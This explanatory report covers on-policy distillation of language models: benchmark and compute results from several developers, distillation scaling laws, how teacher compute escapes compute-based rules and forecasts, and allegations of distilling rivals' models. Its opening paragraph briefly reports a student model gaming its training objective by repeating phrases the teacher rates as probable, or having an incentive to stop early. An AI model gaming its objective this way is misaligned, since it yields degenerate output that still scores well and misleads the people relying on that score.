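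Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability. The repeated phrases in *MiniLLM* are a counterexample, because the teacher can assign a high probability to bad text. Scoring each token separately, as Thinking Machines does, removes the incentive to stop early but may not remove the incentive to repeat phrases.

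### Qwen3 and the Thinking Machines replication

Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on teacher-written text, and used only mathematics and programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
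| Off-policy distillation (starting point) | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not reported |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results on all three tests with a tenth of the GPU hours. The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher, which also went through reinforcement learning. But the Qwen team needed its large models anyway and could use them to train six smaller ones.

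The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation and did not change with reinforcement learning. This is thin evidence, because each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the increase is a single problem, as is the similar increase on AIME 2025.

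Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with a different starting point. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 teacher-written answers, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts.

Thinking Machines estimates that training the student on more teacher-written answers until it reached 70% would take 9 to 30 times as much compute as the on-policy stage. It did not run this alternative, but estimated from the trend that it would take about 2 million prompts in total. The on-policy stage took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), half of them for the teacher's scoring. Training on the extra teacher-written answers would take 1.5 × 10²¹, or 9 times as many. If the teacher also had to write those answers, the total would be 4.9 × 10²¹, or about 30 times as many.

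Neither figure includes the first 400,000 answers, which both routes need. Counting them reduces the saving to about 3.4-fold if the teacher's answers already exist and 4.4-fold if they do not. The figures also leave out the compute used to train the teacher. However, they overstate the compute used to run it, because Thinking Machines assumed the 32-billion-parameter model when the actual teacher was Qwen3-8B, which performed slightly better in this role. The 9-fold to 30-fold saving over reinforcement learning is inferred rather than measured. Thinking Machines judged from Qwen's GPU hours that reinforcement learning would take about as much compute as the 2-million-prompt alternative.

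Thinking Machines compared reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation directly in another experiment. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. The company's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and a student that copies the strategy can skip the search.

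### Teachers no larger than their students

In that last experiment, the teacher and student were the same size. By 2026, several developers were using same-size teachers to combine skills rather than to compress a model. Reinforcement learning on one skill often weakens another, so it is difficult to train a single model on everything at once. Developers can instead train several copies of a model, each in one area, and distil these specialists into a single student. For each problem, the student writes an answer and the specialist in that area scores it token by token.

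Xiaomi did this for a model with 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for each token. By default, it combined the teacher's token scores with a reward for the whole answer. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists the student's score on each benchmark before and after distillation, alongside the score of the best teacher for that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
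|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

For creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, so merging made the student worse at it. The student beat the best teacher on 8 of the 12 benchmarks in the full list. This is a strong result for a single model, but it doesn't support the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain.

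According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used on-policy distillation from specialists to replace the entire stage in which its previous model had learned many skills together through reinforcement learning. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences from the student to each specialist. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, not just for the token the student chose. It is unclear how much the fuller comparison helps. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a 1.5-billion-parameter student, scoring only the chosen token worked about as well as comparing up to 64 tokens per position.

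NVIDIA also used more than ten specialists for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and merged them in two rounds. New specialists for the second round started from the model the first round produced, so they could build on its combined skills. In areas without a specialist, the model from before the merging acted as the teacher, which discouraged the student from drifting. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar design for the Super model, with four specialists and a 10% share for the model itself, but the Lightning model had no such stage.

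The same method can restore skills that later training has damaged. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 through several stages of reinforcement learning, each with a different aim. In the final stage, it used the models saved at the end of earlier stages as teachers, with prompts from those stages (*GLM-5* (2026)). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also takes its teachers from the model's own training run, choosing the saved version that did best in each category.

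In a small experiment by Thinking Machines, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the company score to 41%.

On-policy distillation can also cause forgetting if a student learns from specialist teachers one after another. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one logic score fell from 43.2 to 30.6 while the student learned to code. This drop is a reason to train with all the specialists together.

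Self-distillation needs no second model. The model answers a question, then scores its own answer with extra information in its context, such as a worked solution. If a step is much less likely with the solution in context, training makes that step less likely even without the solution. Li, Zuo and colleagues cite several 2026 studies that used this approach for continual self-improvement.

### When a stronger teacher does not help

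Li, Zuo and colleagues also found that a better teacher can fail to improve the student. Their student was DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the student model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it in mathematics. The other teacher, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, but the student did not improve at all when trained with it.

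Li, Zuo and colleagues then used JustRL-1.5B as the student. When the teacher was the student's own earlier version, from before reinforcement learning, the student lost everything it had gained from that training. When the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model, the student fell to almost the same level, even though this teacher was better than the student. The two teachers had learned from the same data, and the researchers conclude that both gave the student nearly the same token probabilities.

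Another 7-billion-parameter teacher, which had undergone additional reinforcement learning, produced large gains in the 1.5-billion-parameter student, so a simple capacity gap does not explain the failure. Li, Zuo and colleagues propose that a teacher must offer abilities the student has not already met in training, and that the two must reason in compatible ways. They measure compatibility by how many of the student's most likely tokens are also among the teacher's. In successful runs this overlap rose from about 72% to over 91%, while in failed ones it barely moved. If the overlap is low, it helps to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first, as Qwen did.

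These conditions may explain why merging specialists works well. The specialists share the student's origin, so their reasoning is compatible, and their separate training gives them abilities the student lacks. But the experiments covered only mathematics and models with up to 7 billion parameters. It is also hard to measure before training whether a teacher offers new abilities, which limits the use of this condition for choosing one.

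Long answers are a further difficulty. Li, Zuo and colleagues got the best results when they limited answers to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable, and the instability spread from the ends of the answers towards the beginning. They also tested having the teacher finish answers that the student had started. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but when it took over after 16,000 tokens, the gap was only 2 points. On-policy training therefore moves part of the original mismatch from the student to the teacher, which has to judge text it would not have written.

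The takeover test probably exaggerates the problem, because it used only answers longer than 16,000 tokens, many of which may have been impossible to correct, and the teacher was as small as the student. Results from large models are mixed. Xiaomi's student closed almost nine-tenths of the gap to its best teacher on SWE-Bench Verified, where a model repairs software over many steps, but less than a third on BrowseComp, which can require long chains of web searches.

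## What distillation costs and how it changes forecasts based on compute

The compute savings that the Qwen team and Thinking Machines reported for on-policy distillation exclude the teacher's training, which can account for most of the compute a capability requires.

### A scaling law for students

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied these costs in pre-training. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1.

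A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of data. For ordinary training, it has the form

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are fitted constants. The loss is the cross-entropy on real text, so lower is better. For a distilled student, Busbridge and colleagues fitted

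Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) · [1 + (Lₜ/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/Nₛ^α + B/Dₛ^β)^γ

Lₛ is the student's loss, Lₜ is the teacher's, and L₀ is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The constants take new values.

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying. The last factor shrinks the penalty as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a student with unlimited size and training data would match its teacher exactly. The two factors before it raise the penalty as the teacher improves. Their effect takes one of two forms, depending on whether the teacher or the student is the stronger learner, with the change at Lₜ/L₀ = d₁.

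The capacity gap follows from this. Suppose a better teacher lowers Lₜ from 2.4 to 2.2 but raises the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4. The student's loss rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so the better teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues observed this pattern in experiments and found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher with very long training can therefore be as hard to copy as a large one with the same loss, so the gap depends on learning ability, not just on size. This fits the Gemma Team's result that a large teacher was better only in long training runs, since longer training lowers L₀ and makes the student the stronger learner.

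The law predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. But it covers loss on web text, not benchmark scores, and provides little information about students that learn from reasoning traces or from scores on their own answers.

### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues compared each student with a model of the same size that used the whole compute budget for ordinary training. When the teacher's compute wasn't counted, distillation gave the lower loss up to a threshold in compute or tokens that rose with the student's size. Past that threshold, ordinary training did at least as well. With enough data, a model trained directly on text can reach the lowest loss its size allows, but a distilled student can do so only with the optimal teacher.

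When the compute budget included the teacher's training, ordinary training always gave better results than distillation. The opposite would have been surprising, because it would mean that training a second model first works better than training directly on the objective. Distillation therefore saves compute only below the threshold, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students. When the budget covered all of the teacher's compute, the optimal teacher was only slightly larger than the student, because scoring tokens with a large teacher takes a lot of compute.

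Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token, and training it takes about three times as much, or 6N. Busbridge and colleagues warn that this rule is inaccurate for small models that read long texts, but it is adequate for a rough comparison. The following example shows how the compute is divided. A student with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens.

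| Cost | Calculation | FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²⁰ | 4% |
| Scoring the student's tokens with the teacher | 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 14% |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10²² | 82% |

The total is 1.46 × 10²² FLOPs, about 24 times the compute used in the student's own run. If ten such students shared the teacher, each would account for 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and 16% of that would come from its own run.

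### What compute counts leave out

If ordinary training would need 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs to match this student, a forecaster who counts only the student's run will record a tenfold gain in efficiency. But the first student took 2.4 times as much compute in total as ordinary training would have. The second student from the same teacher takes 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a 2.3-fold saving over ordinary training. The total compute for the first student is the relevant figure for predicting when somebody will first reach a capability, while the compute for an additional student is the better guide to how quickly the capability will spread afterwards.

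Rules based on training compute have the same problem, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined in an article with writers from Google DeepMind. Such rules usually add up the compute for one model's pre-training and post-training and apply extra scrutiny above a threshold. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 was about a quarter of the pre-training compute. But the rules typically leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If the project in the table were 10,000 times larger, it would use 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, but only 6 × 10²⁴ would count under a rule that covered just the student's run. The teacher might cross the threshold itself, but that does not help if the concern is the student, which another company may own and release.

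Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% covers only the student's training run, which also needed BERT's probabilities and a copy of half its layers. If BERT had not already existed, producing DistilBERT would have taken more compute than producing BERT.

### Estimates of efficiency gains

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. The lowest comes from a 2024 paper on pre-training by Anson Ho and others. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. This estimate covers only catch-up algorithmic progress,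 the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI has also reviewed the literature and offered a best guess.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | about 3-fold | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 |
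| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Models at the frontier of capability, without distilled ones |
| Epoch AI | about 10-fold (2 to 50) | A judgement covering all training compute, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | The cheapest model to reach each capability level, 2023–2025 |

Ho and colleagues assumed that capability equals k log F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result is sensitive to k, since the Llama 2 family alone gives a 4-fold reduction and Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold reduction. They left out distilled models because compute from other sources might distort the relationship, but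 developers often do not disclose whether a model is distilled.

MIRI's method is simpler. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them and fits a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. For distilled models, the method counts only the compute for their own training runs, because its figures come from Epoch AI, which leaves out the generation of synthetic data. This is a sensible choice for measuring how capabilities spread, since later developers can learn from earlier models, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as the rate at which compute requirements fall at the frontier itself.

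Even as a measure of catch-up, 60-fold is probably too high. Some of the trend lines are based on two or three models, and their slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The estimate also depends heavily on how efficient the first model to reach a given level was. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with 6.6 × 10²⁵. About half a year later, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 with 5.8 × 10²⁴. That is 86 times less compute than Grok 4 and 11 times less than GPT-5, which scored slightly higher. The compute figures for both American models are speculative.

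Developers of later models can also tune them to benchmarks that did not exist when the earlier models were trained. Epoch AI thinks this should make readers only slightly more sceptical, because the newer models do generalise to some extent. Another problem is that reasoning models replace some training compute with inference compute, which is used when the model answers. In MIRI's own check, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 after 7.5 months with about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to run because it wrote far more tokens. MIRI considers this minor for assessing catastrophic risks, since a single dangerous task would still be cheap to run. It matters more for ordinary commercial work, where running costs can determine whether anyone uses a model.

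No one has measured how much of these gains comes from distillation. It cannot explain all of them, because Ho and colleagues still found rapid progress after trying to exclude it. Epoch AI points to better data (including distillation, filtering and human-written material) and to a few innovations that save more compute at larger scales. In one study it cites, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so scaling up alone would look like algorithmic progress.

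*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay by a self-described non-expert, proposes distillation as the main reason that the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls about threefold each year. This is plausible because a small student costs less to run, however much was spent on its teacher. The essay does not extend the claim to training efficiency, where it treats the contribution of better data as uncertain.

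In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ FLOPs, and that outside estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). He credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic staff clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026). The post describes the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

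The disclosure supports the view that compute predicts capability less well than it used to. It is not evidence about distillation, because better algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning can also lower the compute a model needs. If outsiders also overestimated the compute of older models, the catch-up rates that start from those models are too high.

### How far small and open-weight models trail

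Measuring how many months small models lag behind the best models avoids the problem of counting compute. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer, since developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

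Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closer to the frontier when their size isn't limited. Epoch AI estimated that they lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Distillation contributed to some of these small models. One of them, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen, matched the GPQA score that o1-mini had reached four months earlier. Most of the other models combine several methods, and the lag in months does not show how much each method contributed.

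### How much of the catch-up comes from copying

A developer can distill a model it does not own. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused those three, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies said this breached the terms of use and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. DeepSeek allegedly used the material to train R1 and V3. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but describe these campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

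Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) estimates that training on a rival's outputs probably reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. The essay compares this saving with the gap in spending between developers. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined.

The evidence for that figure is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Results from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models suggest savings of several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, so the estimate depends heavily on the benchmark. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on the savings from distillation. Human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the smaller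 model does worse on some benchmarks, and mini models are often weak at recalling facts.

Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, more than 20 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. That is enough to improve post-training considerably, but it could not replace pre-training, since it is only a twentieth of the two trillion tokens on which Google trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The agencies' figure of "billions of tokens" for six companies combined is too vague to test this estimate.

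Other evidence suggests that copying is not the core of the strategy. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could take most of what they needed from Claude. Models also usually need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own to reason well across many kinds of task. And the on-policy methods that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu AI describe need the teacher's probabilities, which these companies can get from their own specialist models but generally not from a commercial rival. They may still have copied at an earlier stage, for instance to get the first reasoning traces for training those specialists.

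Copying most likely shortens the lag and lowers the cost of catching up, while the companies' own research and compute account for much of their progress. Restrictions on access would test this better than any of these estimates. If American companies kept their strongest models for selected customers, as Epoch AI notes they could, companies that rely mainly on copying should fall behind within a few model generations.
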